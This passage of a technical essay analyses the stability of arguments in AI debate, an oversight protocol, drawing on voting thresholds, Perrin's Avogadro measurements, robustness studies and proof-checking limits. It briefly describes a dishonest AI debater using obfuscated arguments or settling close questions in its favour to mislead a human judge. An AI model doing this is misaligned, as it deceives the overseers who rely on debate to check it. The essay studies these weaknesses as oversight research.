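The aggregator can still be a simple majority vote. But every case that keeps the promise is now at least five percentage points from the threshold, so ρ is at most 11 however many studies there are. Without the promise, the closest result among 99 studies has ρ = 50, and among 99,999 studies it has ρ = 50,000. In general, a promise gap that extends a distance w on each side of one half limits ρ to (0.5 + w)/w. (Gap amplification is a different technique, which rewrites a proof so that any flaw affects a large part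 of it.)

### Who decides whether a case is in the gap?

The limit on ρ holds only if the promise is true, and someone may have to show that it is. If Alice must show that at least 55% of the studies support her claim, then 55% is the new threshold. If the true share is 56%, her margin is one percentage point and ρ is 56. Adding a second gap around 55% would create the same problem at the edges of that gap.

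A promise can be harder to check than the question it accompanies. In an example from Even and colleagues, the promise is that exactly one of two logical formulas can be made true. Checking this is probably harder than finding out whether a single formula can be made true.

Skipping the check and narrowing the gap instead would leave few cases inside it, but would also make ρ larger. Suppose that, across many questions, the true share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A gap of five points on each side of 50% excludes 10% of the questions and limits ρ to 11. Narrowing the gap to one point on each side excludes only 2%, but allows ρ to reach 51.

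The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about trained debaters allows far fewer exclusions. With one level of subclaims and ε = 1%, about one question in 12,000 may lack a stable argument if ρ is 11, and one in 260,000 if ρ is 51. The permitted fraction shrinks faster than the gap does, so when the shares are spread this evenly, no gap width satisfies the theorem, which requires close cases to be rare to begin with.

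A different version drops the promise and accepts either answer inside the gap. "Yes" is acceptable whenever the share is above 45%, and "no" whenever it is below 55%. Nobody has to determine whether a case lies in the gap, and Alice can defend whichever answer has the larger margin. If half the studies support the claim, she can argue that the share is above 45%, which has a margin of five points and ρ = 10. For every possible share, at least one acceptable answer has a ρ of 10 or less.

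The drawback is that close questions no longer have a unique answer, so two honest debaters can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A debater with an agenda can also settle every close case in its own favour without giving an unacceptable answer.

Ambiguity in subclaims can also make the main claim ambiguous. Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims to hold, and all ten lie in their gaps. Alice can make the claim come out true by answering "yes" ten times, or false by answering "no" once. The result is reliable only if the aggregator would return the same one whichever acceptable answers she gives. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, so they don't cover this version as they stand.

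### Buridan's principle

The problem at the edges of the gap is an instance of a more general one. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that nothing can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time. He named the principle after the philosopher Jean Buridan. In the traditional story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two equally distant bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

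Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. Let A_t(x) be the ass's position at time t if it starts at x. If it starts at a bale it stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems behave continuously, so a tiny change in x makes only a tiny change in A_t(x). As x goes from 0 to 1, A_t(x) must pass through every value between 0 and 1. So there is always a range of starting points from which the ass has not reached either bale by time t, even if t is long enough for it to starve.

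Lamport argues that adding a rule for cases of indecision, a common suggestion, doesn't remove the problem. A driver at a railway crossing could stop whenever he can't tell whether it is safe to cross, but he would still have to decide whether he can tell. Similarly, a judge who may answer "too close to call" has two boundaries to worry about instead of one. Random noise doesn't solve the problem either, since it is as likely to push Buridan's ass into indecision as out of it.

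Computer engineers face this problem when a circuit reads a signal that is still changing. If 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1, the circuit may pass on 2.5 volts, which some components read as 0 and others as 1. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites a proof by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or even detect this state. Failing to detect it is like being unable to tell whether a case lies in the gap.

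The computer can usually use either reading of a changing signal, as long as all its parts use the same one. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short delay makes failure negligible. His principle is therefore only a small practical obstacle to a debate that accepts either answer inside the gap. But if only one answer is correct, allowing more time to settle on an answer doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

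Engineers can also design circuits that contain an undecided signal without amplifying it, as *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) describes. An aggregator similarly contains an ambiguous subclaim if its output is the same for either answer. In general, such circuits can be exponentially larger than ordinary ones, although special storage elements reduce the extra size to a linear amount.

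Lamport's argument applies to reading ballots, where marks vary continuously and an official has to decide whether each one counts as a vote, but not to comparing vote totals, which are whole numbers.

### Graded answers

The two ways around Lamport's principle are to allow unlimited time or to give up the discrete decision. For a question about evidence, the second means answering with an estimate and an interval.

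Suppose 51% of a large set of studies support a claim, and Alice says that the share is between 46% and 56%. Errors would have to shift the count by at least 5% of all the studies, in either direction, to make her wrong. Giving every study the same dual weight then shows that ρ is about 20. In general, an interval that extends a distance w on each side of the true share has ρ = 1/w, wherever that share lies. If the true share were 50.1%, the claim that most of the studies are in favour would have ρ = 501, but an interval of the same width centred on the true share would still have ρ = 20.

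The ends of the interval are thresholds too, but Alice chooses them after seeing the evidence, so she can keep the truth well away from both. The rules of the debate would have to reward narrow intervals, or she could always answer "between 0 and 100%".

Graded answers can also reveal agreement that yes-or-no verdicts hide. *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) compares two studies of anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Both estimated that people who took the drugs had a 20% greater risk. In the first, the confidence interval ran from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase, with a p-value of 0.091. In the second, it ran from a 9% to a 33% increase, with a p-value of 0.0003. The first paper described its result as contrasting with the second, although the estimates differed only in precision.

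More than 800 people signed the comment by Amrhein and colleagues. In the same year, the executive director of the American Statistical Association and two co-editors told researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Mayo (2019) opposed abandoning p-value thresholds. One argument for keeping them is that when a threshold is set in advance, researchers are less free to choose what counts as success after they see the data. That is a good reason to fix the threshold early, but a result with a p-value of 0.049 is still not much stronger than one with a p-value of 0.051.

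An estimate with an interval is more useful when the answer feeds into further reasoning, or when its users have different thresholds. A doctor treating a patient with a weak heart may worry about a 10% increase in risk that another doctor would accept.

### When somebody has to decide

Some decisions require a yes or no answer. A regulator must approve or reject a drug, and a developer that has set a capability threshold for its AI models must say whether a new model has crossed it. How much a mistake matters depends on how much the consequences of the two answers differ near the threshold. If a drug's benefits barely outweigh its harms, approving or rejecting it has similar consequences, so a mistake does little harm.

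Elections are different, because a candidate who loses by one vote loses the whole seat. In November 2026, four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by a single vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). Treating both answers as acceptable would be intolerable, so officials recount the ballots and follow fixed rules for ties.

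In the same month, both candidates for mayor of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, received 1,401 votes. State law breaks such ties by drawing lots, and officials planned to draw a name from a bag (Sanders, 2026, *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*). The loser could still ask for a recount.

Drawing lots still leaves a threshold, because somebody has to establish that the result is a tie, but it reduces how much a single ballot can change a candidate's chance of winning. Virginia also breaks ties at random, so the disputed ballot took Simonds from a win to an even chance of winning. One more vote for Yancey would have broken the tie and taken her from an even chance to a loss.

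When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the decision-maker can move the threshold to one end of the gap. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid approving useless drugs might require support from 55% of the studies instead of 50%. Cases near 55% would still be unstable, but most of the studies would still support a drug approved by mistake at 54%.

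## Which real questions have stable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have an "optimistic hope" that the questions people care about fall into two classes. In exact questions, such as whether a mathematical proof is right, the answer depends precisely on individual subclaims. In evidential questions, such as whether a drug works, it depends on many noisy pieces of evidence, few of which matter much alone. A debate protocol could then treat the two separately, with debaters writing mathematical subclaims as proofs for Lean to check and arguing about the rest in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law.

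The division does not quite follow subject boundaries. A legal claim is partly a conjunction, because the claimant has to prove every element. With four elements, that step has ρ = 4, the same as a two-thirds majority, so it does little harm. A large number of necessary parts causes trouble in any subject. Some arguments fit neither class well. The physics puzzles that defeated the debaters in 2020 had exact answers, but people argued about them in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check as it stands.

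In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in those experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and that they might have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also thought it was easy to find questions without a compact, stable argument, though such questions might be rare. Barnes cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which an AI system might learn to translate a language from a huge body of text, with no paired translations and no speaker to check its work. The system may settle on one meaning for a word because it fits slightly better in thousands of sentences. Each sentence is weak evidence, and judging it requires knowing what the other words mean. The system could have the right translation without any short argument for it that a person could follow.

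A question is a counterexample only if it has no stable argument that Alice could find, because she needs only one. She loses on average when she uses an unstable decomposition, so training should push her towards a stable one if she knows of any. Computing ρ can show that a particular argument is unstable, but it is much harder to show that a question has no stable argument, and a failed search doesn't prove it.

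### Proposed test sets

Jacob Pfau suggested using "proof advice" problems to estimate how often debaters can find stable arguments. In each problem, the debaters argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't tell which proof the textbook uses by checking the mathematics. The debaters have to argue about which proof is clearer or more natural, as researchers do when they advise each other on what to try next. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in these problems.

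The design has the advantage that anyone with the textbook can look up the right answer. But if an honest debater lost, it would be harder to tell whether no stable argument existed or the debater had failed to think of one.

In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a list of research problems, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. It also wants a benchmark for research advice on which scores don't simply rise with computing power and with training on checkable tasks. Debate questions chosen because they allow obfuscation would show whether a protocol can cope with it, but not how common such questions are. Estimating that would require a sample chosen without regard to how the debates turn out.

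Barnes also wanted a stricter standard of success, in which well-trained judges engage deeply and reach the right answer very reliably. Many experiments test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow, and shallow examples are unlikely to contain the long arguments in which obfuscation appears.

### Thirteen routes to Avogadro's number

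Until such test sets exist, the best evidence comes from science, where people have long asked whether a conclusion survives if part of its support fails. A famous case is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument, made in the early twentieth century, that atoms exist. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance (about 32 grams of oxygen, for example). The closing table of Perrin's *Atoms* (1916) lists thirteen ways of measuring it.

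| Phenomenon | Values of N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid (four methods) | 65, 68.3, 68.8, 69 |
| Scattering of light in fluids near their critical point and in the sky | 75, 60 |
| Radiation from a hot black body | 64 |
| Charged particles falling through a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity (four methods) | 60, 62.5, 64, 71 |

If molecules did not exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the blue of the sky and the decay of radium to give nearly the same value of N. Perrin concluded that the existence of molecules was close to certain. He also noted that N appears in all thirteen equations, so eliminating it leaves twelve equations that relate only observable things. For example, a physicist could measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and predict how fast grains a thousandth of a millimetre across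 will spread through water.

In debate terms, suppose the conclusion needs a majority of the thirteen methods to be sound, and all of them are. Then ρ = 13/7, or about 1.9. If each method has a 10% chance of being unsound, the conclusion fails at most 19% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would fail about once in 10,000 cases.

The errors were not fully independent. Perrin calculated N from the helium that radium gives off, from the radium lost and from the heat released, but all three calculations use the same count of 34 billion helium atoms per second from each gram of radium. The three values of N are proportional to that count, so a 10% error in it would shift them all by 10%.

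Perrin's own judgment also connected some of the results. The American physicist Robert Millikan had obtained 59 from charged droplets. Perrin distrusted a large correction in Millikan's calculation and had a colleague, Roux, repeat the work in Perrin's laboratory. Roux got 69, which Perrin noted was practically the same as his own result from Brownian motion. Perrin used Roux's measurements to revise Millikan's figure to 65, and listed the droplet method in the final table at 68. The modern value is 60.2, so Millikan's original figure was closer than the revised one. Perrin's thirteen values average about 66, nearly 10% too high.

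None of this threatened the conclusion that molecules exist, because values of 60 and 75 support it equally well. But an argument's stability depends on how much its author claims. The same thirteen experiments also seemed to support the claim that N lies within 2% of 66, which would have been false.

The lower levels of the argument are more delicate because each method relies on its own theory, corrections and measurements. A method that works only if ten assumptions hold has ρ = 10 at that step. But Perrin often had more than one way to support an assumption. Coko points out in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories* that he used several means of determination at many levels, including for the quantities and theoretical assumptions used to calculate N. In a later article, *Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories* (2020), Coko adds that Perrin also used the agreement between the values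 of N to support the assumptions behind each method.

Philosophers disagree about how much the numerical agreement contributed to Perrin's case for molecules. Coko says that those who cite Perrin as the classic example of converging evidence rarely analyse his argument, and that most of those who analyse it play down the convergence. Deborah Mayo, for instance, presents his work on Brownian motion as a severe test of the kinetic theory of gases. Coko thinks the agreement was crucial in convincing other scientists, but that earlier experiments helped. By the end of the nineteenth century, they had ruled out so many other causes of Brownian motion that molecules were already the most plausible explanation.

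Coko also distinguishes robustness from multiple determination. A result is robust if it stays the same when the experimental setting changes, and multiply determined if independent procedures agree on it. Others use "robustness" for both. For example, Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* treats Perrin's case as representative of robustness arguments. The distinction matters for the surveys of published research below, most of which vary the analysis on the same data.

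### When models agree because they share an assumption

The biologist Richard Levins gave an influential account of such reasoning in 1966. Every model in population biology contains false simplifications, so he proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to anything that people can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways.

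Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little by itself. If at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if they are all false, as Levins supposed, they may agree only because they share a mistake. Wimsatt had already discussed an example from research on group selection, in which traits spread because they help whole groups survive. Mathematical models had generally implied that group selection could rarely matter much. When Michael Wade reviewed them in 1978, he found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

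Levins replied that the method is meant to examine the shared part. If models share a plausible core and differ in everything else, their agreement suggests that the result follows from the core, and observation then has to show whether the core is true. Michael Weisberg developed this into a procedure in 2006. The modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the structure they have in common, and states that the result follows where that structure exists. On this account, agreement supports that conditional statement, but showing that the structure exists takes separate evidence.

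Jonah Schupbach argued in 2018 that a new method adds support if it would probably have given a different result had some rival explanation of the earlier agreement been correct. Someone might suspect, for instance, that Perrin's grains and droplets gave similar values only because both calculations used Stokes's law for the drag on a small sphere. Counting the atoms that radium gives off can settle this in a way that a fifth experiment with grains could not, because the count doesn't use Stokes's law.

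An argument can be very stable and still be open to Orzack and Sober's objection. If Perrin's thirteen methods also depended on one shared assumption, that assumption would be a sensitive block by itself and would raise ρ from 1.9 to 2.9. The argument would still count as very stable, but if the assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the conclusion could not be more than 90% certain, however many methods agreed.

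In robustness analysis, a conclusion can be more certain than any of the evidence for it, but only if the errors in that evidence are at least partly independent. Stability doesn't provide this extra certainty, since ρ is at least 1 for any step whose conclusion can be overturned. An argument can therefore be stable and still rest on a shared mistake. In that case the honest debater is wrong about a subclaim, and the completeness guarantee doesn't apply.

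### Dropping a little of the data

Perrin's case is a success that historians selected with hindsight. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) tests ordinary research by estimating how few records one would have to drop from a data set to change a study's conclusion. The method uses a fast approximation to find the most influential records, then reruns the analysis without them to check.

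One of their examples is an experiment in Oregon, where officials used a lottery in 2008 to decide who could enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Among more than 20,000 survey respondents, lottery winners reported better health on all seven measures, and most of the p-values were well below 0.01. Yet for most measures, removing about 0.5% of the respondents reversed the effect. For one measure, removing 10 people made the result no longer significant.

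These figures set a ceiling on ρ. We can treat each record as the subclaim that it belongs in the sample. If removing less than a share α (alpha) of the records cannot change the conclusion, ρ is at most 1/α, as for any argument that survives errors in a fixed share of its subclaims. The table applies this to the direction of the effect in five of the results that Broderick and colleagues examined. Their approximation may miss a smaller set of records that would reverse the direction, so the ceilings could be somewhat higher.

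| Estimated effect | Records removed to reverse it | Share of sample | Ceiling on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers in Mexico, poor households that received them | 697 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Medicaid, good or better general health | 275 | 1.2% | 85 |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, their better-off neighbours | 30 | 0.7% | 143 |
| Medicaid, days of good mental health | 123 | 0.6% | 175 |
| Small loans in Mexico, business profit | 1 | 0.006% | 16,500 |

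A high ceiling doesn't mean ρ is high. In the study of small loans, a single household out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on profit was negative or positive. If every set of removals that reverses the result includes that household, ρ is 1, and Alice can defend her conclusion by supporting one record very well. ρ is large only if many different small sets can each reverse the result. The fragility index of a clinical trial is more informative about ρ, because patients in the same group with the same outcome are interchangeable.

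More data does not necessarily make a result more stable. Broderick and colleagues show that sensitivity to dropped records depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, and does not disappear as the sample grows. The usual standard errors do shrink, so a large study can produce a very precise estimate that still depends on a fraction of a percent of its records. Similarly, adding studies does not make a close majority vote more stable if the share in favour stays the same.

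Removing extreme values may not help either. The cash-transfer study had already excluded households with very high consumption, all of them among the better-off neighbours. The result for those neighbours was still the fragile one, since dropping three households changed whether it was significant.

A finding that an effect is *not* significant is even easier to overturn. If the sample is large enough, dropping even a tiny fixed share of the records can always make the result significant. In the Indian study of small loans, removing one household out of nearly 7,000 did so. An honest Alice would do better to defend an estimate and its interval than the claim that the study found no effect.

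Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to apply to slightly different populations. This matters in practice because surveys always miss some people, and those people may differ from the ones surveyed.

### Many analyses of the same data

Researchers can also keep all the data and change the analysis. *What is replication?* calls this a test of robustness and distinguishes it from two tests that people often confuse with it: reproducibility, which means repeating the same analysis on the same data, and replicability, which means testing the claim on new data.

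Two large robustness studies appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data for each of 100 claims, one from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

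The other study, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), covered 110 articles from leading journals that required authors to share their data and code. Over 85% of the published claims were reproducible from these files. In the robustness checks, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. More experienced research teams found lower robustness, so the 72% may partly reflect how hard the reanalysts looked for problems.

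AI agents produced a much lower figure in November 2026. For *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 re-examined 324 finance and accounting papers. Each paper used one of 13 natural experiments, such as a change in short-selling rules that applied only to some shares. The agents listed the choices behind each paper's main estimate, such as the sample, outcome measure and control variables, and the defensible options for each choice. They then ran every combination of options for each paper's four to eight most important choices, 62,409 analyses in total.

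On average, 25% of the analyses of a claim kept the published direction and had a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no analysis met both conditions. Regardless of p-value, 68% of the analyses kept the published direction.

Several differences help explain the gap between 25% and the figures above 70%. Human analysts mostly try only the choices they consider sensible, while the agents tried all the combinations, including some that perhaps no researcher would have picked. The agents also had to rebuild the data for nearly all the papers, sometimes from substitute sources, and they reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. On average, 41% of the analyses supported the published result when the agents had reproduced the original estimate, compared with 14% when they had not. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore come from errors or differences in reconstruction.

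The reproduced claims also show most directly how small changes affect a result. When the agents could identify a paper's own analysis and reran it with their standard method of judging significance, the claim held 81% of the time. Changing one choice in the analysis lowered the figure to 64%, and changing three or more lowered it to 47%. In 16% of all the papers that claimed an effect in a given direction, a single choice decided the outcome. The claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. The original papers did not discuss 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claims.

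Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible study's result to hold under every defensible analysis. Some of these analyses add noise or change what the estimate measures, which can make a true effect lose statistical significance.

### Using a fragile finding in a debate

These surveys measure how often particular published analyses hold up under changes, while ρ depends on which decomposition Alice chooses, and she does not have to defend a paper's preferred analysis. If 74% of a large set of reanalyses support a claim, she can argue that most of them do, and that argument has ρ of about 3. If only 25% support it, she can argue that most of them don't, which is equally stable. However, both figures are averages over many studies, and the argument for a claim that 52% of the analyses support would be much less stable, with ρ = 26.

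This changes the question as well as the argument. Agreement among most reasonable analyses is evidence for a claim, but Orzack and Sober's objection applies because all the analyses use the same data. If the researchers recorded the outcomes wrongly, a thousand reanalyses may agree on a false result. Deciding which options are reasonable also takes judgment, and a debater who writes the list can fill it with minor variations that favour one side. Even an honest count gives good and bad analyses equal weight. One attempt to improve on this is the 18-question survey in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, in which each team rates how suitable the research design is and how strong the evidence is.

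Testing claims on new data would give Alice something closer to Perrin's separate methods, but more claims fail that test. *What is replication?* reports that 90 of 190 claims (47%) in the social and behavioural sciences succeeded in six replication projects. Results near the significance threshold do worse. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that in experimental economics, which has a better record than psychology, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size. Much of the evidence a debater could cite is therefore likely to be wrong or inconclusive. That makes ε large, and a small ρ can't compensate. With ρ = 3 and a 40% chance of error in each subclaim, the stability bound allows the conclusion to be wrong every time.

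The surveys partly support the hope that evidential questions have stable arguments. In the *Nature* study, changing the analysis seldom reversed an effect, and in finance the direction of an effect survived far more often than its significance. So part of the fragility comes from asking whether a result crosses a significance threshold, and Alice can avoid this by making a weaker claim about direction alone. But the Medicaid results show that even the direction of a highly significant effect can depend on one respondent in 200.

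These numbers also don't measure what share of questions have a stable argument. Researchers publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones, so the literature contains many results that only just crossed the threshold. A question may have stable support from several fields even if every study of it is fragile. Conversely, an estimate may hold up in every reanalysis while the inference from it depends on one untested assumption, such as that nothing else changed when a new law took effect.

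## Can an unstable argument be rebuilt as a stable one?

Alice may know a claim is true but have only a fragile argument for it, such as a chain of steps that must all hold. She could try to repair the argument by collecting several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. She could also rewrite it so that any error shows up in many places, or turn its exact parts into formal proofs for a computer to check.

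### Voting on several pieces of evidence

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and taking majority votes along the way. The same idea works for arguments when errors are independent. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, and Alice's evidence for each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion is wrong 9.6% of the time. If she has five independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim and goes with the majority, each subclaim is wrong about once in 100,000 cases and the conclusion about once in 10,000.

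In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Definition 8.1 covers arguments with s pieces of evidence for every question a human would have to judge, where each piece is very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. Under Theorem 8.3, if s is large enough, Alice can rebuild the argument to meet that version's stability condition, which required each step to halve any errors.

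The proof bounds the error in one step of the argument. The rebuilt argument has κ (kappa) copies of each subclaim, each resting on its own evidence. Even if Bob's probability for every copy is off by ε, each copy is wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, whether or not the others are wrong. If the step has w subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose κ so that the majority of a subclaim's copies is wrong with probability at most ε/(2w). The probability that any of the w majorities is wrong is then at most ε/2.

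This takes a great deal of evidence because the copies can't share any. κ copies of a claim need κ times as much evidence, and this multiplies at every level, so an argument with d levels needs κ^d separate pieces for each question a human judges at the bottom. Since κ is always more than 3, an argument with six levels needs more than 729 pieces per question. There probably aren't that many independent ways to find out, for example, which version of a library a server is running.

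The July 2026 version no longer contains the theorem. Under its definition of stability, which allows errors to be correlated in any way, von Neumann's construction makes a conjunction less stable. Suppose Bob attacks ten true subclaims, each supported by one piece of evidence. He says that exactly one piece is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 10% chance of being wrong. With five pieces for each subclaim, he only has to say that three of the five pieces for one subclaim are wrong. If every piece is equally likely to be among those three, each has a 6% chance of being wrong, so ρ rises from 10 to about 16.7.

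A different voting rule can avoid the increase, but no voting rule can bring ρ below 10. Bob can always say that all five pieces for one of the ten subclaims are wrong, which makes the conclusion false while giving each piece only a 10% chance of error. To lower ρ further, Alice has to change what the conclusion depends on. If she finds an argument that needs only eight of its ten subclaims, ρ falls to 3.3 when all ten are true.

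### An assumption nobody could check

The theorem also makes the safety of the debate depend on the evidence being independent. In the rebuilt argument, majority votes replace the original human answers, so the debate is about a slightly different question. The proof that the two questions almost always have the same answer assumes independent evidence. If the evidence isn't independent, both debaters can be honest about the rebuilt question and still reach a false conclusion about the original one.

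Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could verify independence by asking the human-judgment oracle. A judge can check whether one piece of evidence is correct, but independence depends on how often the pieces would be wrong together across many possible cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say whether they are independent. They left open whether stable arguments exist under a weaker assumption and when people can find independent evidence in practice.

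*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum note, describes a simple way for the assumption to fail. Suppose every piece of evidence depends on the same hidden premise. When the premise is false, which happens 10% of the time, every piece is wrong, and otherwise every piece is correct. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds. Testing pieces one at a time would not reveal the problem.

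Weaker correlations also limit what extra evidence can do. Suppose there are s pieces, each with the same chance of error, and any two errors have correlation r. Let v be the variance of a single error, counting a wrong piece as 1 and a correct one as 0. The variance of the share of pieces that are wrong is

v × (1 + (s − 1)r)/s.

For n independent pieces the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pieces that would give an equally precise average:

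n = s/(1 + (s − 1)r).

As s grows, n approaches 1/r, so with a correlation r of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The table assumes that each piece is wrong 10% of the time.

| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with a shared blind spot | Effective sample size at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
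| 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 4.8 |
| 25 | 1 in 6 million | 10% | 20 |
| 101 | less than 1 in 10^23 | 10% | 50.5 |
| 1,001 | practically never | 10% | 91 |
| 10,001 | practically never | 10% | 99 |

The formula for effective sample size describes the precision of an average. Correlation matters far more for a majority vote, which fails only in extreme cases. A majority of 100 independent pieces would almost never be wrong, but a majority of correlated pieces with an effective sample size of 100 can be wrong much more often. Suppose a shared blind spot makes every piece wrong in about one in 900 cases, and errors are otherwise independent. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time overall, this produces a correlation of 0.01. The majority is then wrong in at least one in 900 cases, however many pieces there are.

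The forum note describes a total blind spot as the worst case for a given correlation, but this is a mistake. It is worse if barely more than half of the pieces fail together, because that is enough to flip the majority and can happen more often at the same correlation. For a large number of pieces, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's) limits the chance that at least half are wrong to

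rε(1 − ε)/(rε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²),

where ε is each piece's chance of error. With ε = 10% and r = 0.01, this is about one in 180, which is five times the failure rate with the total blind spot.

A common suggestion for reducing human error, proposed in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), is to rephrase a question or ask several people, then take the majority answer. This helps with slips of attention, which different people make at different times, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if people always judged negative-sounding claims to be less probable. Irving replied that such biases can do damage even if people check every branch of the argument, so a debate that reproduces the result of a full check would contain the same error.

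### Spreading an error through a whole proof

Alice could instead change the form of the argument. The most famous result of this kind is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in the 1990s. It lets anyone rewrite a mathematical proof, making it only moderately longer, so that a checker needs to read just a few randomly chosen symbols. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check ten times brings the chance of accepting a false statement below one in 1,000, however long the original proof is.

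Polynomials are one way to spread an error like this. Suppose a proof of 1,024 steps produces a list of 1,024 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1,023 takes these values at the points 1 to 1,024. Alice works in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and writes down the polynomial's value at every element. If the field has about a million elements, her new list has about a million entries.

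Changing even one of the original numbers produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 1,023 points, so about 99.9% of the entries in the long list change. A single random comparison would therefore almost certainly reveal a change to just one of the 1,024 original numbers.

The checker also has to test whether the steps follow from each other, which requires turning the logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). These formulas also give a value when A and B are numbers other than 0 and 1, so the checker can test them at the extra points as well as the original ones.

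If Alice could rewrite every argument this way, long chains of reasoning would no longer be a problem for debate. The 1,024-step proof would need only a few checks, whereas it takes on the order of 1,024 debates as a conjunction.

### Why human judgment gets in the way

A step such as "clause 4 of this contract is clear" has no formula, and the only way to find out whether it is true is to ask a person. To test the rewritten argument, the checker would need the person's verdicts at the extra points of the field, but those points don't stand for any question. If 17 stands for "Is clause 4 clear?" and 18 for "Is clause 5 clear?", nearly all of the other million numbers stand for nothing. Even if a person gave answers at those points, the answers would not lie on the right polynomial.

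The PCP theorem does not relativise, which means that it can fail when everyone involved can query a black box. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no system of short proofs can cover all computations that query a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed. This remains true even if the prover and checker can exchange messages and the prover's computing power is limited. Chen and colleagues explain that if the outcome depends on every one of many random answers, the checker has to verify them all.

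Human answers are not random, so there might be a shortcut that exploits their regularities. But a method that treats the judge as a black box has to work for every possible pattern of answers, including random ones.

Li and colleagues proved a similar limit for debate. Take an argument with d levels in which every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different. A checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whatever the answers turn out to be, needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries to the oracle. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. For the proof of 1,024 steps, it comes to about 820 queries. (They include any that Bob makes, so there is no conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes only one query but Bob goes through every step.)

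The limit would not apply if someone could open the black box. Li and colleagues consider this implausible because it would mean reading the code that implements human judgment. People can read the code of an AI model trained to predict a person's verdicts, but a proof about the model's output would only establish what the model predicts the person would say.

### Extra questions that Alice can't answer

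Human verdicts can be extended to the extra points on paper. Suppose two bits label each question, so there are four questions, and call the answers f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁, each 0 or 1. Their multilinear extension is

f(x, y) = f₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + f₀₁(1 − x)y + f₁₀x(1 − y) + f₁₁xy.

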